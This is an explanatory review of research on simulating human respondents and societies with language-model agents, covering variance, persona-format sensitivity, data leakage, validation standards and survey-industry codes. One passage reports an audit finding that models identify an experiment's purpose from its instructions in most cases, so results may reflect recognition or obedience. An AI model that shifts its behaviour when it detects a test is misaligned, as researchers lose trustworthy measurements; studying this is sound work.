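In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described models in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose each resident of a town gets vaccinated once a certain percentage of the town has, and these thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points. Anyone with a threshold below zero gets vaccinated without waiting for others. Now suppose a simulation matches the mean exactly, but its thresholds have only 0.70 times the human spread, as the survey answers did in Park and colleagues' simulations based on demographics.

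| Round | Vaccinated, real residents (spread of 15 points) | Vaccinated, simulated residents (spread of 10.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 1% |
| 4 | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 46% | 1% |
| 6 | 92% | 1% |
| 7 | 100% | 1% |

In the real town, enough people volunteer early to bring in the next group, who bring in the next. The simulated town has too few early volunteers because its agents are too alike in their willingness to join, so the process stalls. In a survey, the same lack of variation would have left the average answer unchanged.

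The outcome of a vote can also depend on how much voters' preferences vary. Suppose a third of residents rank pharmacies first, mobile clinics second and home visits third. Another third rank clinics first, home visits second and pharmacies third, and the rest rank home visits first, pharmacies second and clinics third. Two thirds then prefer pharmacies to clinics, two thirds prefer clinics to home visits, and two thirds prefer home visits to pharmacies, so the votes form a cycle in which every option loses to another. If all the simulated residents gave the same typical ranking, one option would beat both of the others.

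Some social patterns can emerge even when all the agents are alike. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, two kinds of residents live on a grid and follow the same rule, for example to move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. Each move leaves fewer of that kind behind, which can prompt others to move, and the neighbourhoods end up far more divided than any resident wanted. Wu and colleagues cite a version with language models that also produced segregation, although the agents were fairly uniform. Using agents that all resemble an average person may therefore do little harm in a study like this.

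### What researchers have checked

Wu and colleagues chose their 21 studies from leading AI conferences and highly cited papers. Fourteen compared the simulation with human data or published findings about people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and seven of those found less variation among the simulated agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked about outcomes that depend on variation, such as polarisation or tipping points, and only four of these checked both averages and variation.

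Most of the studies drew modest conclusions. Eighteen claimed only that a general pattern appeared in the group, without giving exact proportions or interpreting individual agents. Others went further, including one that described its simulated stock market as realistic without comparing it with a real one.

Wu and colleagues also found studies that contradict one another. In Prisoner's Dilemma games played over many rounds, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues reported that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated far more than people do and forgave partners who defected (betrayed them) in up to 30 percent of rounds. Elif Akata and colleagues found that models can defect for the rest of the game after one betrayal. In a third study, where agents shared a limited resource, most models took too much and exhausted it. The games, models and prompts all differed, so any of them could explain the disagreement.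 Fontana's team also found that Llama 3 was much more exploitative than Llama 2. Studies of simulated surveys conflict in a similar way, with Argyle reporting a close match to human answers and Bisbee reporting unreliable regression coefficients.

### Small changes that grow

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that researchers should claim only as much as they can support by testing whether their results survive reasonable changes to the simulation. They call for the least testing in studies that only suggest hypotheses, more in studies that claim to explain why a pattern arises, and the most in studies that advise on policy.

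The main example in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026, October update) is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The personas described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and the researchers varied only the format. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a descriptive bulleted list. The largest gap between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

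The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points when it played a copy of itself and by an average of 27 points when it played four simple programs with fixed strategies, so much of the gap came from the interaction. Interaction also widened the gap for Claude and Gemini, but narrowed it by 9 points for DeepSeek.

A small difference between formats can grow when agents interact. Suppose one format makes an agent defect spontaneously in 10 percent of rounds and another never does. Against a program that always cooperates, their cooperation rates differ by 10 points. Now suppose each agent plays a copy of itself, and both stop cooperating for good once either has defected. The chance that neither defects spontaneously in a given round is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that both are still cooperating after nine rounds is 0.81⁹ ≈ 15 percent. Over ten rounds, the agents that sometimes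 defect cooperate 42 percent of the time on average and the others 100 percent, a difference of 58 points.

In their other test, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The agents posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. When the starting network had slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46 to 54 percent. Real networks also differ in how often they link like-minded people, so the finding concerns the conditions in which echo chambers form.

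Sensitivity to formatting is harder to excuse. When the team rewrote the bulleted personas as prose, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same kind of action 99.7 percent of the time but the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. A measure of how much agents interact with those who share their views fell by 0.194. In the May paper, that measure differed by 0.145 between the least and most like-minded starting networks, so reformatting the personas had a larger effect than changing the starting network.

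The team's results also changed between versions. In May, GPT-5.2's echo chambers grew stronger when agents saw more posts, but the probability that an agent was active in a given round made no significant difference. In October, that probability made a significant difference and the number of posts did not.

Testing many versions of a simulated society can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, estimated that a modest simulation of 100 agents cost $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025 and $100 with a better one. Running every combination of ten values for each of two settings ten times takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model or $100,000 with the better one. (The paper gives half a million for the better model, but this doesn't match its price per run.) Researchers can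 limit the expense by testing the choices most likely to affect their claim.

As with simulated surveys, stable results can still be wrong about people. Ye and colleagues say that only separate comparisons with people can show that the results match human behavior.

### Three explanations for one outcome

Suppose 40 percent of the residents in a simulated town refuse a vaccine, the same share as in a real town. The model may have learned from its training text how vaccine rumours usually end, many residents' personas may have included distrust of doctors, or the residents may have persuaded one another. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, argues that different combinations of these three mechanisms can produce the same results, so a good fit to real data can't show that a pattern emerged from interaction.

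The difference matters to an agency that wants to intervene, because persuading the most talkative sceptic to stop posting would help only if residents influence one another, not if the refusals came from the personas. The paper accepts that GPT-4 predicted survey experiments well and that simulations can supply forecasts and hypotheses. It argues that researchers should not treat simulations as evidence about a social process unless they state and test the assumptions that link the simulation to that process.

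In the "naming game", a program pairs agents at random and each picks a name from a list, earning a reward if the two match and a penalty if they don't. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found that groups of language models settled on a shared name without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) countered in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the same result would appear if the models were repeating what they had read about such games. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team agreed that such contamination is an important methodological challenge.

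Recall and obedience are both plausible explanations for the results in much of the literature. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited 576 simulation studies for design flaws. In the September 2026 version, six leading models could identify the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases. About half of the prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. One study of fake news, for example, told its agents to show confirmation bias. Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six of the audit's standards. When the team repeated five experiments under those standards, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed.

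A model can recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour, so these figures don't prove that most results are artefacts. An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8 percent, and Zhou and colleagues take the rise since then as a sign that stronger models make the problem worse. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the larger set of studies.

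Experiments on the simulation itself can help separate the explanations. The agency could stop residents from seeing one another's messages. If 40 percent still refuse, persuasion isn't the cause. It could also remove the distrust from the personas, or replace the flu vaccine and the rumour with invented ones that the model can't have read about. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers move from matching a pattern to changing the supposed cause and measuring the result, and that they repeat the test with other models and wordings.

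### Explaining without predicting

Defenders can point out that simulated societies were hard to validate even before language models. In older agent-based models, programmers wrote the rules of behaviour by hand, often from intuition. Larooij and Törnberg report that other researchers could almost never replicate these models, and that some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. It would be unfair to hold language models to a standard that the older models never met.

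A simulation can also be useful without forecasting anything. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation, which explains how segregation could arise, though the model doesn't predict the map of any city. Wu and colleagues see such explanation as the main purpose of social simulation and regard replication and prediction as secondary.

Readers can follow every step of Schelling's segregation model because its rule fits in one sentence, whereas a language model's rule is spread over billions of parameters. Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations built on language models are too complicated to serve as clear theories and too loosely tied to data to serve as empirical findings. Even a transparent model can mislead, because showing one way a pattern could arise doesn't show that it arose that way. Larooij and Törnberg note that Schelling's model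 leaves out structural racism and discriminatory lending, so a reader could conclude that segregation arises naturally from private preferences.

They suggest using the new simulations to explore ideas early in a project. For example, the flu agency could read the simulated conversations for rumours it hadn't thought of, then check whether real residents have heard them.

### What a convincing validation would look like

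Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of interacting agents and found that 15 relied only on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Most studies reported a single run. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed had tried at least some variations, perhaps because they had chosen prominent papers. The field is growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

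In *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (ICML 2026), Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues call on the field to consolidate before it expands further. They want shared benchmarks, open data and evaluation procedures that other teams can repeat, and warn that people may otherwise use untested simulators for high-stakes decisions. The benchmarks would have to cover interaction between agents, because most existing ones test isolated tasks, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out.

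Larooij and Törnberg hold that researchers should check the mechanism or outcome the simulation is about, use data from people, and report many runs. A study of how a recommendation algorithm affects users should therefore compare what agents and people share after seeing a post. Checking whether the agents write like people would provide little evidence about the algorithm's effect.

The naming game would suit such a test because groups of people can play it too. Researchers could let each group settle on a name, then plant a small, randomly chosen number of participants who insist on another. Before any people play, the researchers would run the simulation with several language models and persona formats, and register forecasts of how often groups will switch names for each number of planted participants. They would compare these forecasts with those from a simple rule-based model and from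 agents that can't see one another's choices. The simulated groups should also differ from one another as much as the human groups do.

Each group counts as one observation, so the test needs many people. Researchers need about 36 groups for each number of planted participants to have an 80 percent chance of telling a switching rate of 50 percent from one of 80 percent. With 25 people per group, comparing two numbers of planted participants takes 1,800 people.

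Researchers can't run an experiment on polarisation across 36 countries, but they could check parts of the simulation against experiments. For example, they could compare how much people and agents change their views after reading a neighbour's post, and whether those changes vary as widely among agents as among people. They could then fit the simulation to one period and register a forecast for the next in several countries, including some where an intervention such as a new election rule takes effect. A forecast that only continued the existing trend would do well in most of these countries, so those where the trend breaks would test the simulation best.

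## Proposed rules for which questions simulation can answer

The flu agency has to choose its reminders this autumn, long before validation studies will settle how far to trust a simulation. Researchers, professional associations and polling organisations have proposed rules to use until then. Some restrict the questions a simulation may answer or the claims a researcher may draw from it. Others only require researchers to disclose how they produced the data.

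### Matching the check to the question

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Wu and colleagues propose testing a research question by imagining that every simulated person behaves like the population average. If the question could still be answered, it needs little variety among participants. Examples include which way average opinion is moving and whether a market can reach a stable price. Questions about inequality, polarisation, tipping points or the influence of a small group fail this test because their answers depend on how people differ. For those questions, Wu and colleagues want researchers to show that simulated answers vary about as much as people's do, and they warn that current models may be unsuitable.

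The thought experiment is easy to misapply because a question that sounds like it is about an average can depend on the spread of answers. The agency wants a single number, how many more people will get vaccinated, but suppose only people who answer 6 or 7 go to the pharmacy. If everyone gave their group's average answer, 4.20 or 4.50, nobody in either group would go. The real effect comes from people near the top of the scale.

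Wu and colleagues also distinguish three levels of claim. The agency could make a qualitative claim about the group ("the extra sentence raises intention"), a quantitative claim about the group ("it raises intention by 0.60 points"), or a claim about an individual ("the bus driver refused because his neighbour had a sore arm"). If the simulated average matches the human average but the simulated answers vary too little, Wu and colleagues accept the qualitative claim, urge caution about the quantitative one, and call the individual one "interpretive overfitting", because nothing shows that any real person reasons that way.

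If the average is also wrong, even the qualitative claim may fail, so researchers have to compare averages with human data before making any claim. Making a model fairer can cause this error. For example, a model trained not to express prejudice would give a misleading average in a study of how prejudice affects hiring.

Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report the spread of answers as well as the mean, and to look for published studies that contradict their results and explain the difference. For simulations that run over many rounds, they recommend checking that each agent keeps its persona, because persona drift can change the group in ways that look like social influence.

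Researchers who make only qualitative claims can still be wrong if they misjudge how much variety the question needs. In the threshold model of vaccination, too little variety changed the result from everyone in the town getting vaccinated to almost nobody.

### Exploring and confirming

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which searches for effects worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis the researcher has already stated. They accept partial evidence of a model's accuracy for exploratory research. For confirmatory research, they want researchers to correct the simulated answers with a human sample, because the usual statistical guarantees don't hold otherwise.

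In principle, a researcher could also use uncorrected answers for confirmation if there is no leakage and the errors cancel out, the two conditions that Ludwig and colleagues give. The first condition is hard to meet with the largest proprietary models, which have imitated people best in several comparisons, because their developers typically don't release the training data.

Requiring correction would rule out a common kind of argument. Hullman and colleagues describe a paper that reproduced the direction and significance of effects in trust games and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. Another paper found that a model's purchases responded realistically to prices and proposed the model as a substitute for asking consumers. Under their rule, both findings would justify using the models only to choose the next human study.

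Simulation also has limits when used for exploration. Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks, and that even a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads when real effects are small.

### Stating the assumptions

The 2026 position paper that separated recall, obedience to the persona and genuine interaction as explanations for a simulated result calls on NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to adopt a stricter rule. Researchers who present a simulation as evidence about people, and not just as a source of hypotheses or forecasts, would have to state its assumptions in a testable form and then try to refute them.

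The agency assumes, for example, that the extra sentence changes the simulated bus driver's answer without changing his vaccination history. The agency can test this by asking simulated people, with and without the sentence, whether they got vaccinated last year. The proposed identification standard would make that check a condition of publication instead of just good practice.

The identification standard nearly reverses the priorities of Wu and colleagues, who put explanation ahead of prediction. It accepts forecasts, since anyone can compare them with what happens, and sets its strictest requirements for explanations. For claims about causes, the identification standard is more convincing, because comparing means and variances can't reveal whether the model is only repeating what it has read.

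### What professional bodies ask for

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June 2026, defines participants as human beings and reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from them. Researchers who use simulated answers must explain how they generated them, report the number of human responses, and describe any human checks on the AI's output. If the agency combined answers from 200 people with 10,000 simulated ones, it would have to report the 200 and tell readers that the other 10,000 were simulated.

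The code leaves open when simulation is appropriate, but a task force that AAPOR commissioned, with members from Gallup, Pew, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau, gives some guidance. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), rates simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It supports using them to test a questionnaire before people receive it, but considers it riskier to fill gaps in human data with them and riskiest to replace people altogether. It also advises against reporting how many simulated respondents a study used, because the number depends on technical details and reveals little about quality.

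Behavioural scientists have a separate checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in July 2026. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues asked a panel of experts to vote on candidate items in two rounds and kept the 14 that more than two thirds of the 80 voters in the final round supported. These include the exact model version, the exact prompts, human validation of the output and shared code. Its authors disagree about what simulation can do but evidently found it easier to agree on what its users should disclose. They include Argyle, Ashokkumar and Willer, whose studies made simulation look promising, and Crockett, one of simulation's best-known critics.

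In 2025, the international market research code shared by the trade body ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce was updated to define synthetic data and synthetic personas and to put more emphasis on transparency and human oversight, according to Kalkine Media's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code*.

Some organisations that run or average polls refuse to use simulated responses. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center said in May that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it leaves out simulated ones, though it expects many more of them. In early 2026 the survey company Qualtrics began letting clients combine human and synthetic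 panels on one platform, and the company Simile raised $100 million to build AI systems that predict human behaviour.

### Where the proposals agree and conflict

| Proposal | Accepts simulation alone for | Asks for more before | Would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qualitative group patterns, if the average matches people's | Exact proportions, or any question about variety | Calling a simulated stock market realistic without comparing it with a real one |
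| Hullman and colleagues | Choosing hypotheses and designs | Confirmatory estimates | Studying trust in general after a model passes some trust games |
| Identification standard | Hypotheses and forecasts | Claims about how people behave and why | Presenting simulated echo chambers as evidence of how real ones form |
| AAPOR | Takes no position | Using the words "poll" or "survey" | Publishing simulated answers as a poll |
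| Feuerriegel and colleagues | Takes no position | Publishing without full reporting | Reporting only that a study used "ChatGPT" |

All three research proposals allow simulation for generating ideas, but none accepts a close match with human results in one study as enough to replace people in the next.

The two proposals conflict over numerical estimates. Suppose the agency corrects its simulated answers with a human sample and estimates an effect of 0.30 points. The simulated answers still vary too little, so a literal reading of Wu and colleagues' rule would let the agency say only that the sentence raises intention, not by how much. Hullman and colleagues would accept the estimate, because the correction removes the model's bias even when its answers vary too little. They are right about averages and average effects. Wu and colleagues' restriction makes more sense for uncorrected simulations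 and for interacting agents, where researchers seldom have the human answers that a correction needs.

### Six questions in order

Together, the proposals and the evidence behind them suggest six questions to ask before simulating:

1. **What quantity does the decision need?** Simulations have done best at ranking effects, worse at estimating their size, and worst at reproducing the spread of answers or predicting individuals.
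2. **Is the outcome a text answer or an action?** For an action, the researcher also needs evidence that simulated answers predict what people do.
3. **Is there human evidence nearby?** This means results for similar treatments, people and outcomes. Without them, nobody can estimate the simulation's error.
4. **Could the model have seen that evidence?** If so, agreement may be recall, and the researcher needs newer results or some that nobody has published.
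5. **What does an error cost, and who pays?** A dull email subject line costs its sender little. A badly designed clinic costs its patients a lot.
6. **Will people be tested afterwards?** If so, a false lead wastes effort but probably won't become a finding.

If the answer to the last question is yes, weak answers to the three before it are acceptable, because the human test will supply the missing evidence about whatever the simulation selects. Without a later test, simulation alone is reasonable only if the first four answers are favourable and mistakes would do little harm. For example, a charity could use it to choose between two subject lines for a weekly newsletter if it has records of past ones to check the model against. When mistakes would do serious harm, the researcher should at least correct the simulation with a human sample. If the question is about an action, the sample should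 record what people did.

### Four cases

| | Choosing 5 of 50 messages for a trial | A cash grant's effect on incomes | Opinion after last week's event | A small minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Ranking | Size | Percentage | Spread, and differences from others |
| Outcome | Vaccination | Earnings | Text answer | Text answer |
| Nearby human evidence | Past reminders | Trials elsewhere | Polls from before the event | Little |
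| Could the model have seen it? | Only published results | Probably | Yes, but not the event | Perhaps |
| Cost of an error | A good message lost | Public money and families' welfare | A false report of what the public thinks | Services that don't fit the people who need them |
| People tested afterwards? | Yes | Only if the government runs a trial | Seldom in time | Seldom |

The agency should simulate the 50 messages, since a bad choice will show up in the trial, but the simulation may well screen out the best message. If true and simulated effects follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, the best message has roughly a 43 percent chance of being among the simulation's top five, compared with 10 percent for a random pick of five. At a correlation of 0.2, the chance is about 20 percent. At 0.5, the agency would have to test about 18 messages for an 80 percent chance of including the best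 one. If it can test only five, it could use the simulation to choose three or four and have experienced staff choose the rest, since people and models make partly different mistakes.

A government considering a cash grant needs a trial. A simulated recipient can describe plans for the money, but earnings also depend on the harvest, local employers and what the neighbours do with their own grants. Asking a model to forecast the trial's overall result is more promising. Suppose monthly incomes have a standard deviation of $150 and the government will expand the programme if the grant raises them by $15, or 0.10 standard deviations. In Vivalt's test on economics trials, GPT-6 Astra's root-mean-square error was about 0.12 standard deviations, or $18 here. A forecast of $15 would therefore be consistent with both no effect and an effect twice as large. The forecast can still help to plan the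 trial, which needs about 1,570 people per group to detect a $15 effect.

On the fourth question, a model that has no data on last week's event can't repeat published polls about opinion after it. That would normally be reassuring, but the model also lacks information about what changed. Rothschild and colleagues consider comparison with people especially important on new topics, because earlier human results may be out of date.

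A quick poll is the better choice, since even THESEUS, which came very close on Donald Trump's approval rating, did much worse on newer or less prominent questions. At $5 an answer, polling 400 people costs $2,000 and estimates a percentage to within about 5 points, if the sample is close to random.

Simulation is least suitable for studying small minority groups. Rothschild and colleagues think models are likely to be less accurate for groups that cost more to survey, so simulation would save the most money where its errors are largest. Research on minorities also often covers sensitive topics. Hullman and colleagues report that, in the 156 experiments Cui and colleagues simulated, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent on socially sensitive topics.

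Giving small groups more of a survey's interviews often works better than simulating the missing people. If recent migrants are 2 percent of the population, a random survey of 1,000 people reaches about 20 of them, and a percentage for migrants has a standard error of 11 points. Reserving 200 of the 1,000 interviews for migrants lowers that to 3.5 points and raises the standard error for everyone else only from 1.6 to 1.8. Migrants will probably cost more to recruit, so the survey may have to include fewer than 200. Simulation can still help beforehand by identifying confusing questions and, as Rothschild and colleagues suggest, groups that need more interviews.

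### Where the rules lack evidence

Wu and colleagues ask researchers to check variance but have no minimum for it, and they call on the field to establish one. There may be no single minimum that works for every simulation. In the threshold model of vaccination, the simulated town ends up fully vaccinated, like the real one, only if its spread of thresholds is at least about 81 percent of the real spread. If the mean threshold were 20 percent instead of 25, 61 percent of the real spread would be enough. Demographic personas with 70 percent of the human spread would therefore be adequate when the mean is 20 percent but not when it is 25.

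Researchers also haven't settled how closely a simulated effect should match a human one. Shao and colleagues show that the human study limits the choice of margin. The agency's human effect has a standard error of 0.063 standard deviations, so no independent simulation, however good, can pass with a margin below 1.645 × 0.063 ≈ 0.10. A prediction of no effect passes with any margin above 0.25. A pass can therefore distinguish the simulation from one that predicts no effect of the reminder only if the margin is between 0.10 and 0.25.

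Many published experiments are too small for a strict margin. With a margin of 0.10, no simulation could have passed on 63 percent of the 156 hypothesised contrasts that Shao and colleagues took from the *Nature* archive. A margin of 0.10 requires at least 540 people per group, compared with 136 for 0.20. Researchers also have to fix the margin before seeing the predictions. If they could pick one for each contrast afterwards, a model that did not respond to the treatments would appear to respond on about 49 of the 156, compared with fewer than two at a fixed margin of 0.20.

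No proposal defines how near the "nearby" human evidence has to be. A study of flu reminders in Ohio is clearly near a study of flu reminders in Michigan, but researchers can only guess whether it is near enough to a study of measles reminders in Lagos. Manning and Horton avoid this problem by sampling at random from a defined list of games, but their solution covers only questions about games on that list.

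Expert votes are also weak evidence that a checklist improves research. The GUIDE-LLM items on leakage, bias and comparison with other models missed the two-thirds threshold, so Feuerriegel and colleagues list them as optional. A study could complete all 14 required items and still report a result that the model had memorised.

The six questions share this weakness because they are based on separate studies of each problem, not on a comparison of projects that used them with projects that didn't. Laboratories could collect the missing data with little extra work. Hullman and colleagues suggest that they routinely publish how they used simulation to choose a study, along with the human results. After a few hundred such reports, researchers could measure how often studies chosen this way succeeded in each field.
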